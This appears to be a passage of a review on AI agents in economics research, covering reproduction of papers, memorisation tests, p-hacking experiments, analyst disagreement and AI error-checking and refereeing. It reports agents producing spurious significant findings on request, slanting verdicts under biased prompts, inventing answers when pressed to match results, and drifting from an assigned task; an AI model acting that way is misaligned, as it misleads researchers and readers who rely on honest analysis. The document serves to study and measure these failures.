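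Agents do worse when they lack the authors' data as well as the code. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used agents, which often lacked both, to redo 324 finance papers based on 13 natural experiments. These are events, such as a change in the law, that researchers can treat almost like an experiment. The agents reproduced 42% of the main estimates for claims about the direction of an effect, and did better when they could find the authors' materials.

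### Improving and extending published work

The largest project is a workflow that Schwartz and colleagues released in September 2026. It uses a language model to reproduce an economics article from its replication package, improve the calculations and then extend the analysis. They ran it on 4,452 packages from five journals. Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic, which did not endorse the results.

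For 496 articles, the workflow found a way to do a calculation more than ten times faster with similar or better accuracy. For 923, or about one in five, it developed an extension that fitted the article's goals and assumptions. An extension of the childcare study, for example, might test whether the subsidy mattered more for single mothers. Any bias in the original estimate could also affect the extension's results.

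The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, 78% of the total, but this does not mean that 78% of published economics is wrong. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) reports on a project that re-examined 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. More than 85% of the results were fully reproducible. About 25% of the studies contained coding errors, not counting minor problems such as missing software packages.

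These findings can all be true because a long article has many places where a discrepancy can occur. The papers that Kohler and colleagues studied had an average of 296 numbers in their tables. If one number in 200 failed to match, independently of the others, a paper with 296 numbers would have about a 77% chance (1 − 0.995²⁹⁶) of containing at least one mismatch. Including the numbers in appendices would raise that chance further.

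A mismatch could come from a typo in a footnote, a change in how newer software rounds, a mistake that reverses the main result, or the model misreading a table. Economists can therefore use flags to decide where to look, but the number of articles whose conclusions change would be much more informative than the number flagged.

Applying one check to many papers may be the most useful kind of extension. Xu and Yang did this for 92 studies that use an instrumental variable, which affects the outcome only by shifting the supposed cause. The study of vote buying in Colombia, for example, used the official limit on the size of polling stations as an instrument for their actual size. Across 215 specifications, the median estimate using an instrument was three times as large as the one from an ordinary regression.

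In studies without a real experiment, this ratio was larger when the instrument was weaker, as one would expect if many instruments also affected the outcome in other ways. An earlier version of this project took about four years to cover 67 of the studies, while the workflow processed the larger set within days. However, it couldn't establish whether any particular instrument was valid, because the data cannot test that directly when there is only one instrument and one cause.

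### Memory or calculation

Many of these papers were probably in the models' training data, so an agent could get the right answer from memory. In the first of three tests for this, Alizadeh and colleagues compared accuracy on papers published before and after each model's training cutoff. Claude Code got 93.3% of tasks right for the older papers and 96.2% for the newer ones, while Codex got 62.9% and 62.5%.

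This is less reassuring if the training cutoffs are later than Alizadeh and colleagues report, because some of the "new" papers could then have been in the training data, especially for Codex. They put the cutoff at April 2025 for Claude Code and May 2024 for Codex, while Kohler and colleagues, who used the same two models, put it at August 2025 for both.

In the second test, the agents had to identify each paper from its anonymised code and data. Claude Code correctly named the title, authors, journal and year for only 6 of the 54 papers, and Codex for none. This is decent evidence that the agents weren't simply recognising papers and reciting their findings, although an agent might remember a result without being able to name its source.

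The third test used 28 social science papers from CORE-Bench. Both agents got every task right when they could see titles and authors' names. Alizadeh and colleagues then removed these, and Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%. They conclude that agents can retrieve or infer answers when they know which paper they are working on. Editing the files may instead have made some packages harder to run, since Codex had answered every task before the edits and left 16.7% unanswered afterwards. Either way, a perfect score on papers an agent can identify is poor evidence that it can do the analysis.

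Kohler and colleagues compared five papers from the *Economic Journal* published before the cutoff with five published after it and found no significant difference, but ten papers are too few to rule out a large one. Requiring the agent to submit a working program was a better protection against memorization. An agent that remembered a coefficient of 0.18 would still have to work out which observations to drop to get it, and one that typed the number in would risk failing the audit.

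Xu and Yang's workflow gets its numbers by running the original authors' code, so nothing Claude has memorised can enter the results. This makes a separate memorisation test largely unnecessary. Coincidental matches are a greater risk. A published coefficient of 0.02 could match an unrelated 0.02 elsewhere in the output, although a whole table is unlikely to match by chance.

Whether the model had memorized the published results also didn't matter for the AI-led teams in 2024. They had uploaded the article, with its results, to ChatGPT, and a reproduction counted only if running the code produced those results. In Schwartz and colleagues' project, a model that had memorized the published number would be more likely to miss a discrepancy than to report a false one. Memorization matters more for the extensions, because an analysis absent from the original article may appear in a later paper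 in the model's training data.

### What a matching number leaves open

A reproduction begins after the authors have chosen the question, found the data and settled on an identification strategy. An agent that gets 3 from the childcare package has fully reproduced the result, whether or not a car plant biased the estimate. Rerunning an agent's own code doesn't show whether its estimate is sound either. The APE project reruns its agents' code, yet an AI audit found at least one severe error in 842 of 1,000 APE papers, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cowen (2026) quotes in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*.

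Original research also has no earlier results to check the AI's work against, which is what makes reproduction such a good test. Kohler and colleagues could see that Claude Code had chosen the wrong party code because they could compare its work with the published coefficients and the original program. In a new study, the same wrong guess that party 100 was the Democrats would have produced a complete table with plausible standard errors and no sign of the mistake.

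## Causal claims and the choice among analyses

An agent can code every variable correctly, run a regression without an error message and still report an effect that doesn't exist. The identifying assumption may be false, as the parallel trends assumption was in the childcare study with the car plant. Or the agent may have tried many specifications and reported the one that looked best.

### Why causal claims lack a proof checker

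A proof checker could certify one part of the childcare study, the theorem that difference-in-differences gives the right answer on average if nobody reacts to the subsidy before it starts and outcomes in the two groups of regions would have moved in parallel without it. But those two conditions are claims about the world, and we can't establish from the data whether they hold.

A more capable program would not solve this. Two countries could have identical employment figures even if the subsidy raised mothers' employment by 3 points in one but only 1 point in the other, where a new car plant added 2. A program given only the figures has to give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about at least one. An agent can improve its chances by looking for more information, such as a news report about the plant, and it may search more thoroughly than a busy economist would. But finding no plant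 would not rule out other causes, such as a new bus route.

Economists therefore test the assumption indirectly, with placebo tests or with a pre-trend test, which checks whether the groups' outcomes moved together before the policy. Both can expose a bad design. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had agents re-examine ten published papers, trying many specifications for each. For one paper, 91 of 192 specifications gave a statistically significant effect in the published direction. The agents then ran a placebo test on outcomes from before the treatment, and only one of the 91 passed.

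Passing such a test is much weaker evidence. Suppose employment in the subsidised regions was already rising by 1 point a year relative to the other regions, and the estimate of this trend has a standard error of 1 point. A test at the 5% level would detect the trend only about 17% of the time. The other 83% or so of the time, the economist would report that the trends looked parallel, and one year of the existing trend would add a point to the estimated effect. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes analysts' skill from their honesty and counts underpowered tests of assumptions among the failures of skill.

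Even a powerful pre-trend test would not detect the effect of a car plant that opened in the month the subsidy began. A placebo test on women without children would detect it only if the plant hired them too. That test could also wrongly indicate a problem, since the subsidy might create nursery jobs that women without children take. One of Gao and Xiao's agents built a placebo test that the true effect had contaminated, and another presented an invalid procedure as a randomisation test. A reviewing agent caught both mistakes before the human reviewers did. Someone still has to defend the further assumption that the policy did not affect the placebo group.

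### The arithmetic of false positives

When the true effect is zero, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time. The chance of no false positives in 20 such independent tests is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one is 64%.

Specifications for one study are rarely independent, because they use the same data. Two regressions that differ by a single control variable usually give nearly the same answer. The table shows how this changes the result for 20 tests of a true zero, assuming normally distributed test statistics:

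| Correlation between any two tests | Chance of at least one false positive | Average number of false positives, if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 16% | 6 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 |

In every row, a search produces one false positive on average, since 20 × 0.05 = 1. Correlation between the tests makes a search less likely to produce any false positives, but when it does, it tends to produce several. A reader who sees six specifications agree may easily mistake the finding for a robust one.

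An agent can run far more than 20 tests. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code data on the behaviour of 100 people and asked whether there were any interesting patterns. Claude Code compared every pair of variables and first reported that more educated people had fewer leisure activities, with a p-value of 0.019. A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there is no true relationship. Even 15 unrelated variables would make 105 pairs, and about two of them would have a p-value that low by chance.

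Searches like this used to take an analyst hours, which limited the number of searches people ran. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), a paper on experiments that compare versions of a product, warns that agents have removed that limit.

False positives also accumulate when each agent runs only one test. If 1,000 agents each test a different effect that is really zero, about 50 will find a significant result at the 5% level, and if people circulate only those 50 papers, every paper in circulation will be wrong. Researchers already reuse the same events, as the finance papers in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* do. If 25 papers on one event each ran one independent test of an effect that was really zero, the chance of at least one false positive would be 72%. Papers that share a data set also share its flaws, so the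 car plant would bias every paper that compared the same regions.

Having many agents test the same effect on the same data adds little evidence. *Single-Dataset Meta-Analysis For Many-Analysts And Multiverse Studies* (2025) points out that the usual methods for pooling estimates assume independent data sources. If 100 agents all estimate the subsidy's effect at 3 with a standard error of 1, those methods would give a standard error of 0.1. The true uncertainty is still about 1, because all the agents used the same sample of mothers.

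### Do coding agents p-hack?

The clearest test comes from Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*. They simulated experiments on an invented employment programme, with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured at two dates. The programme had no effect on anything. They then asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding", and recorded how often it was statistically significant:

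| Model (November 2026) | Share of findings with p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

An analyst who tested each of the 18 outcomes once would find at least one significant effect at most 60% of the time. The agents' higher rates therefore imply that they also searched across subgroups or regression specifications. Luna did the same with data from three published studies in which the treatment was random or invented, and reported a significant effect in 97% of cases.

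The analyses Luna chose were sound on their own. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the same programs on new simulated data with no effect, 4% to 6% of the results were significant, which is the expected rate. The error came entirely from choosing and testing each analysis on the same data, so a referee who checked the final code would find nothing wrong.

They also gave agents the data from David Card and Alan Krueger's minimum wage study, which compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, where the minimum wage rose in 1992, with restaurants in neighbouring Pennsylvania. They asked the agents for the most statistically compelling finding that a difference-in-differences design could justify. Luna reported that the wage increase had added about three employees per restaurant (p = 0.025). In thousands of reruns on random subsets of the restaurants, agents chose a given measure of employment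 at least twice as often when it gave the most significant result as when it did not.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, declined to lead with the smallest p-value and wrote that doing so would overstate the evidence after about 30 looks at the data. Its choice of analysis did not depend on statistical significance. Yet the same model reported false findings in 74% of the simulated experiments, so good behaviour on one task is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another.

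Agents' behaviour has also changed between model generations. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, July 2026) reported that agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached opposite conclusions when told to hold opposite beliefs. One of the questions was whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 models and chose one to report, at a cost of about $1.68. The gap between agents with pro- and anti-immigration beliefs was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with those views. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports across all the questions, and a majority of human reviewers passed 31 of 40 sampled reports.

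Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration test with the same prompts. They found the same pattern with Sonnet 4.6, but no agent running Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna reported a significant result that matched its assigned belief. Luna still produced a compelling finding when people asked for one.

An agent can also slant a conclusion without changing the estimates. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, June 2026) ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT 5.5 on the same immigration question, 20 times each. When the instructions favoured results that supported the hypothesis, the number of Claude Code runs that ended in a verdict of support rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, although the estimates hardly changed. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5. Much of Claude Code's shift came from plans that had no criterion for what would count as support.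 Under the slanted instructions, at least 10 of the 12 such plans ended in a verdict of support.

Prompt framing also affected reproduction. On SocSci-Repro-Bench, a prompt that pressed agents to match the published results made them more likely to invent an answer when none existed. Alizadeh and colleagues found that overall accuracy still held steady or rose, partly because Codex gave up less often on tasks that did have an answer.

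P-hacking is harder to detect from finished papers. The economist Scott Cunningham had Claude Code collect 651 papers from the APE project and sent them to OpenAI's software for analysis, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*. The title is about whether the agents p-hack, but the main aim was to learn what rhetoric agents think people expect in such papers. A large set of papers can reveal a suspicious cluster of p-values just below 0.05, which Gunsilius and colleagues found in their minimum wage reruns, but not which analyses an agent ran and left out.

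### How far agents disagree

Analysts can reach different answers from the same data even when they don't want a particular result. An earlier project gave 164 teams of finance researchers the same data and six hypotheses about how well a market works. The teams' estimates differed from one another about as much as a single team's estimate would vary from sampling error. Researchers call this variation between analysts "nonstandard error".

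Gao and Xiao first reported a similar experiment in March 2026, in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*. They had 150 Claude Code agents, 100 using Sonnet 4.6 and 50 using Opus 4.6, study ten years of trading in one stock market fund. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, while the human project took roughly 27 years of work.

The agents disagreed too, mostly because of a few choices. When asked whether trading volume had grown, agents that measured it in dollars found a rise of about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be right, since a higher share price can raise the dollar value of trading even when fewer shares are traded. This choice accounted for 95% of the variation between agents. Running more agents would not have resolved the disagreement, because the wording of the question allowed either measure.

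In some ways the agents varied less than the human teams. All 150 fitted a straight-line trend, and none used the year-to-year relative changes that 58% of the human teams used, though the wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. Agents that share a model also make similar choices. To measure market efficiency, for example, every Opus agent used one family of measures and 87% of the Sonnet agents used another.

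Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues found more variety on the immigration question, where they compared the agents with 20 of the 73 human teams that had worked on it. Codex's methods were about as diverse as the human teams', and Claude Code produced nearly three times as many estimates as Codex. Most estimates in all three groups were statistically indistinguishable from zero. But in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), independent runs on three data sets often disagreed about whether the hypothesis was supported.

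Gao and Xiao also tried to bring their agents' estimates closer together. Written reviews by other agents led 42% of the agents to change a measure, but the spread of estimates barely changed. Showing agents the five top-rated reports sharply reduced the spread among those that ended up using the same kind of measure, but they seem to have been copying. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. Agreement between agents that have seen one another's work is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

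### Plans, logs and reruns

The oldest remedy for specification search is to fix the plan before seeing the results. If the childcare economist names the sample, the outcome and the regression in advance, there are no alternatives left to search. The plan also needs a rule for drawing a conclusion from the results, as Claude Code's shift on immigration shows. But, like Paperwright's time-stamped plans, it constrains only the run it was written for. It also makes agents less useful, because an agent that isn't allowed to react to the data can't follow up on an unexpected result.

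Logging every attempt lets others see how much the agent explored without restricting its exploration. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* describes audits of completed sessions that check for searches across outcomes or time periods, data excluded after the fact, and experiments extended after someone had seen the results.

An agent can count its own tests and correct for them, but the correction is valid only if the list of tests is fixed beforehand and includes everything the agent might have reported on other data. In the minimum wage study, GPT-6.1 Sol counted 26 tests and multiplied its p-value by 26, from 0.027 to 0.70. But its count ranged from 12 to 1,252 in 200 runs with randomly reassigned treatment, so the list was not fixed. In the simulated experiments, agents never returned the corrected p-value for their headline finding.

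Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that works for agents because, unlike people, they can start again with no memory of what they saw. They rerun the agent on random subsets of the data and record whether it chooses the same analysis:

corrected p-value = reported p-value × (how often the agent chooses the analysis when its p-value is at least that low) / (how often it chooses it overall)

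In the minimum wage study, Luna chose its original analysis in 12.6% of the subsets where the p-value was 0.025 or lower, and in 7.2% of the others. If the true effect were zero, p-values that low would occur 2.5% of the time, and Luna would choose this analysis about 7.3% of the time overall. Because Luna's choice depended on the p-value, the p-value needs to be corrected to 0.025 × 12.6 / 7.3, or about 0.043.

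In the simulated experiments, this method reduced Luna's false positives from 98% to 5%, but it needed 640 reruns for each finding. The corrected test also detected a modest true effect of the programme about half the time, compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance. And the method corrects only for the agent's choices. If a researcher rewrites the prompt because they dislike the result, that is another search, and rerunning the agent will not reveal it.

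### Reporting every reasonable specification

Another remedy is a multiverse analysis, which runs every defensible specification and reports all the results. This used to take too much work for most researchers. In Gao and Xiao's system, one agent lists the possible choices. Another rejects the invalid ones and sets the significance test before anyone has seen an estimate. Other agents then run the analyses and check the code. The median cost was $56 per paper.

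The agents first reproduced the original estimates from the ten published papers and then produced 1,755 new ones. In two papers, no specification gave a significant result in the published direction. The highest share of specifications that did so was 78%, for one outcome in another paper. The direction of an effect was usually more robust than its significance. The papers were not a random sample, so these figures don't describe the journal as a whole.

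The most useful result is often which choice the conclusion depends on. In one paper, the conclusion held in 58% of specifications that used the published definition of the outcome, but in only 2% of those that used an alternative. Readers then know to focus their debate on how the outcome should be defined. Gao and Xiao warn against treating the results as automatic verdicts, since researchers can reasonably disagree about whether an alternative deserves any weight.

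The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, worries that this kind of nuance will disappear once the checks become automatic. She gave Claude Code one of her own papers and asked it to reproduce the results and vary the main decisions. It did so quickly, then summarised the results by how often they were significant. Hullman objects that specifications are not random draws from anything, so this frequency has no clear meaning.

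Suppose 10 of 20 specifications support a conclusion. If an agent adds 30 near-copies of the supporting ones, support rises from 50% to 80% without any new evidence. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their measure counts each specification once, however similar it is to the others. The percentage also depends on which choices the agent identified. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* used a single agent to rate the choices and ran its analysis of each paper once, so it can't show how much the results would differ on a second run.

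Agreement across specifications cannot fix a bad design either. In the childcare study, every specification that compares the same regions could give an estimate near 3 because the car plant affects all of those estimates. Hullman fears more broadly that researchers will "confuse what can be stress-tested with what is worth knowing". If journals screen papers with automatic robustness checks, authors will have good reason to choose questions whose results are likely to pass.

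### Testing on later data

A researcher can sometimes let an agent search freely and then test the result on data the agent has never seen. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, did this with forecasts of euro area economic growth. The task was to combine the predictions of 23 forecasters into one, and a simple average is known to be hard to beat.

Claude Code could edit only one script. A separate program, which the agent was not allowed to change, scored each version on data up to 2016, and a log recorded every attempt. After three searches with 661 experiments in total, Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 and scored each winning method on it once. The table shows each method's typical forecast error divided by that of the simple average, so a number below 1 is an improvement:

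| | Data used in the search | Later data |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| Run 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| Run 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three methods beat the average during the search, but all of them performed less well on the later data, where Run 3's method did worse than the average. This could not have been predicted from the search scores, which were better for Run 3 than for Run 1. The later data cover only 36 quarters, so even the other two methods' improvements over the average could be due to chance.

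The log also showed the agent drifting from its task. Shin had asked it to find a better way to tune one method without combining that method with others. But the instructions also encouraged more radical ideas if progress stalled, and in Run 2 the agent eventually built a different method, which ranked the forecasters and corrected for bias. Run 2 was the most successful of the three runs, but a researcher who saw only the final score might have credited the wrong method.

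Shin notes that later data may not be entirely new to the agent, because a language model may have learned about those years in training. The test also suits forecasts better than causal claims, because a growth forecast can eventually be checked against actual growth. In the childcare study, a new sample of mothers from the same regions could show that the 3 was a fluke. But if the car plant caused the 3, the new sample would give about 3 again.

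## Finding errors in papers written by people and by AI

Many mistakes leave traces in a paper's text, code or sources, although nobody could discover the unmentioned car plant by rereading the childcare paper. AI checkers look for these traces, and during 2026 economists began running the checkers on hundreds of papers at a time.

### How a checker works through a paper

The easiest check is to compare a paper's text with its own tables. If the effect is 3 points in the childcare paper's abstract but 2 points in the table, one of the numbers is wrong, and a reader can spot the mismatch without knowing any economics.

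With the data and code, a checker can also test whether the authors did what they describe. *Trust, but Clone the Repo* does this for an AI-assisted paper on public debate about monuments. The paper's articles started about 21 years later than the authors reported and stopped about 10 months earlier. Of the 61 articles, 21 came from 2023, so the finding that debate "intensified after 2022" may only mean that recent articles are easier to find online.

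People can find other mistakes only by comparing a paper's claims with outside sources. Koyama (2026), in *The New Age of Academic Fraud*, describes a journal submission about textile factories and the left-wing vote in the Ottoman elections of 1918. It had a research question and an identification strategy, and Koyama was about to send it to referees before wondering whether the Ottoman Empire had held elections that year, which it had not. Claude then pointed out that every regression controlled for distance to Petrograd and Moscow. The submission was a study of Russia's election of late 1917 with the country changed.

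Cowen (2026), in *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*, quotes the method and results of a full audit that combined all these comparisons for 138 papers by two prominent economists of inequality. Two agents, one running Claude Opus 5.5 and the other GPT-6 Astra, separately recomputed each paper's headline numbers and checked whether its cited sources supported its claims. A third agent tried to refute every problem they reported, looked for ones they had missed, and graded the severity of those that remained. A "major" problem materially changes a core number, a "moderate" one affects a secondary result or shifts a core one modestly, and a "minor" one is a slip in presentation or arithmetic.

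The agents reported 2,035 problems, 147 of them serious enough to change a headline number. The AI system judged its own findings, and without the same audit of other economists' work, nobody can tell whether 147 is unusual. Of the major and moderate errors with a clear direction, 97% made the paper's claim look too strong. Part of that imbalance may come from the grading scale, which ranks a problem by how far it undermines the headline claim, so an error that made a result look too weak could easily be graded minor.

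### The audit of 1,000 AI papers

Yanagizawa-Drott and Olaf Willner built a checker for the APE papers. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026), they began with a list of possible errors in policy evaluations, called the CRED codebook (Classification of Research Errors and Defects). Their example is a paper that claims to use Census Bureau data and a certain kind of regression, and to find an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Each of these claims is either true or false, so a good checker should test them all.

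They then measured recall, the share of true errors that a checker finds. On papers with a single error, the first reasoning models found around 30%. By February 2026 the best models found five errors in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99%. Recall was lower when a paper contained several errors, as bad papers probably normally do.

*The Economist* published the results for the 1,000 papers in November, in the article that Cowen quotes. An AI checker found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them. The article says only that severe errors include ones that invalidate a headline result, so the threshold is unclear. For human validation, an expert, Bente Presse, judged the findings of an earlier model, Codex 5.5, to measure its precision (the share of reported errors that are real).

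Carnegie Mellon University researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers written by nine AI agents, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). That share, 84%, is the same as in the APE audit, but the match is probably a coincidence because the two teams were looking for different faults. The APE papers date from January to April 2026, and newer models may make fewer errors.

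### One hundred papers from the top five journals

To estimate how often human economists make errors, *The Economist* worked with Refine, which sells an AI tool for checking papers. Refine randomly chose 100 papers that the top five journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026. It ran several leading models on them, and a human reviewer then briefly checked the serious errors. The exercise flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper. One paper in ten had at least one grave error. Other issues concerned interpretation or mismatches between text and tables.

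*The Economist* warned that the exercises behind the 84% figure for AI papers and the 10% figure for human papers are not directly comparable. "Severe" and "grave" may not mean the same thing, and the two checkers differ in how much they catch. People also checked the Refine results, which may have removed false alarms that remain in the APE figure.

As in Li's and Zampa's comparisons, the human papers had also been through a selection process that the APE papers had not. With only 100 papers, a rate of 10% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 18%.

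The number of errors found in a literature depends heavily on what counts as an error. In March, Refine's co-founder Ben Golub reported that the tool found problems in at least a third of papers that referees at top journals had already reviewed, according to Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026). Schwartz and colleagues, who counted any discrepancy with a replication package, flagged 78% of articles. The gap between the APE and Refine figures is wide enough that the AI papers are probably worse, but the two exercises can't show by how much.

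### How often a flag is right

The value of a flag depends on how many papers are flawed to begin with. Suppose a checker flags 90% of flawed papers and 20% of sound ones, and someone runs it on two sets of 1,000 papers:

| | 80% of papers flawed | 10% of papers flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed papers flagged | 720 of 800 | 90 of 100 |
| Sound papers flagged | 40 of 200 | 180 of 900 |
| All papers flagged | 760 | 270 |
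| Share of flagged papers that are flawed | **95%** | **33%** |

The checker is equally good in both columns. In the second, so many papers are sound that even a modest rate of false alarms produces twice as many wrong flags as right ones. The mix of papers an editor sees at a good journal is closer to the second column.

The example also shows how much a human check can change a published rate. An AI audit of the second set would report that 27% of the papers are flawed. If a person then read the 270 flagged papers and removed the false alarms, the reported rate would fall to 9%.

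We can also work backwards from the share of papers flagged to the share that are flawed. If a share p of papers is flawed, this checker flags 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) of all papers. That equals the 84.2% in the APE audit when p is about 92%, so the audit would have understated the problem. But a checker that caught 99% of flawed papers and also flagged half of the sound ones would produce the same 84.2% if only 70% were flawed. High recall alone therefore doesn't establish how many of the 842 papers have severe errors.

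False alarms are harder to measure than recall because someone has to establish that a flagged passage is correct. To measure recall, a researcher can plant errors and count how many a checker finds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, well below the 99% on the CRED test, but Litvak did not measure false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a design that measures them by having the checker also review a clean copy of each paper. Even then, a flag on a clean copy may identify a real error in the original paper.

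Results have improved in tests where experts judged the errors that AI flagged. In May 2025, the best model in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, a test on errors in real papers, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. By December, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had run a checker built on GPT-5 over published papers about AI for *To Err Is Human*, and experts confirmed 83.2% of the mistakes it flagged. The tests differ, so the whole rise can't be attributed to better models.

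A newer model can still flag errors wrongly. In November 2026, a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in astrophysics papers. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, points out that the project had screened about 50,000 papers for problems such as plagiarism, but the 872 errors came from only 659 papers. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey looked at a few of the errors in papers he knew. The first was a statement that simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the statement was perhaps generous but backed by evidence, and the AI's correction relied on a calibration that the field generally avoids. Durrett complains that people ended up spending their time fixing the AI's errors.

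### Locating a flaw in a proof

Checking economic theory is a different kind of test because a false step in a proof may not contradict anything else in the paper. In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) asked several models about the affected result in each of four published papers with flaws that Toda had helped to identify or correct.

The most informative case is a 1985 paper on asset bubbles by the Nobel laureate Jean Tirole, whose error went uncorrected for 40 years. In one part of the proof, Tirole argues that as an asset's value becomes negligible relative to the economy, the interest rate must settle at the level it would have had without the asset. This does not follow, because the interest rate could rise without limit while the economy's capital shrinks towards zero.

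Toda's question named the proposition, yet every model at first judged the result correct. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did list some gaps in the proof, and when Toda asked why the interest rate had to settle, it agreed that the step was unjustified. After several more prompts, it produced a complete counterexample, different from the published one. Refine, which checked the whole paper for $50, flagged only points that Toda considered minor.

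The other three papers went better. The table shows whether each model's first answer identified the problem:

| Paper | Gemini | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tirole (1985) | No | No | No |
| Kocherlakota (1992) | No | No | Yes |
| Miao and Wang (2018) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stachurski and Toda (2019) | No | No | Yes |

The proof in Kocherlakota's paper assumed that a sequence that does not converge must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. ChatGPT Pro gave the counterexample sin(log(t + 1)), which keeps moving between −1 and 1 forever but in ever smaller steps. ChatGPT Pro then proved the original result with an argument Toda found more elegant than the published correction.

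Toda concludes that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. For ChatGPT Pro, this is fair only if naming the right proposition counts as substantial guidance. It may well count, since a referee who receives forty pages does not know which proposition to doubt. The corrections to these three papers had also been public for some time, so they could have been in the model's training data. The correction to Tirole's paper came out in a journal only weeks before the test, and Toda turned off ChatGPT Pro's web search and memory, but a working paper had been online since July 2025. A current model might find that error unaided, but now that the correction is published, it would be much harder to rule out that the model was trained on it.

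Koyama had a similar experience with the Ottoman paper, where a person suspected a problem and the model quickly found the evidence. Toda thinks a competent economist working this way would already do better than a typical referee, partly because typical referees do so little. Ten referees and advisers at four journals assessed the 2019 paper before its publication, and none seemed to have read the proof.

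### AI as a referee

Referees look for mistakes and judge whether a paper is good enough to publish, but there are too few referees. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* reports that 22,977 papers at the conference got an additional AI review. In economics, several of the top five journals were trying out Refine by March 2026.

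*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes, 2025), an early experiment, used GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now several generations old, to evaluate papers. It collected 27,090 evaluations, but of only 30 papers. Each paper appeared under every combination of 30 author names and 10 institutions, plus once anonymously, and the model rated each of these 9,030 versions three times. The model could tell papers in leading journals from those in minor ones, but it had trouble telling AI-generated papers from those in top-five journals. It also rated a paper about 2–3% higher if the named author was prominent, male or at an elite institution.

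In a later version of the study, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested four models on 1,220 papers, including 120 written by AI. The models gave steadily lower scores to papers from lower-ranked journals. In a separate test with author names, three of the four favoured well-known authors. Human referees may be more biased towards such authors. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite an experiment in which 22.6% of reviewers recommended rejecting a finance paper when they saw the name of its Nobel laureate co-author, compared with 65.4% when they saw only the junior co-author's name. An editor can remove the names before a model reads the paper.

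Newer tests have looked at consistency. In October 2026, researchers at the University of Auckland reported on nearly 14,000 AI reviews of papers from a machine-learning conference. According to *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026), the most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5% of papers. This is a strict test, because a model that gave each paper its usual score 94.5% of the time, independently in each run, would pass for only about 57% of papers. Even a model that passed for every paper could be giving the wrong scores.

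Agreement with human referees is a more useful test, but the referees also disagree with each other. The journal editors and board members in the study by Gong, Li and Zhou hardly agreed about which tier a paper belonged in. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* uses papers from The Unjournal, which commissions and publishes expert evaluations, usually two per paper, so researchers can check whether a model differs from one expert more than a second expert does. If it doesn't, the model is about as good a substitute for that expert as another referee would be, though even another referee may not be a very good substitute.

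All of these tests use papers whose authors were not writing for a model. Once authors know that a model will score their work, they can revise until the score rises. Suppose an author generates ten versions of a paper that differ only in wording, and the AI referee's scores for them vary at random with a standard deviation of half a point. The highest-scoring version will, on average, score about 0.8 points above the typical version, although the research is identical. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026, Science News) reports on this weakness. Among the AI-written papers in the 2025 study, which were not deliberately tuned, the models rated Claude's highest and were least likely to recognise them as fake.

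### Whether checking can keep pace

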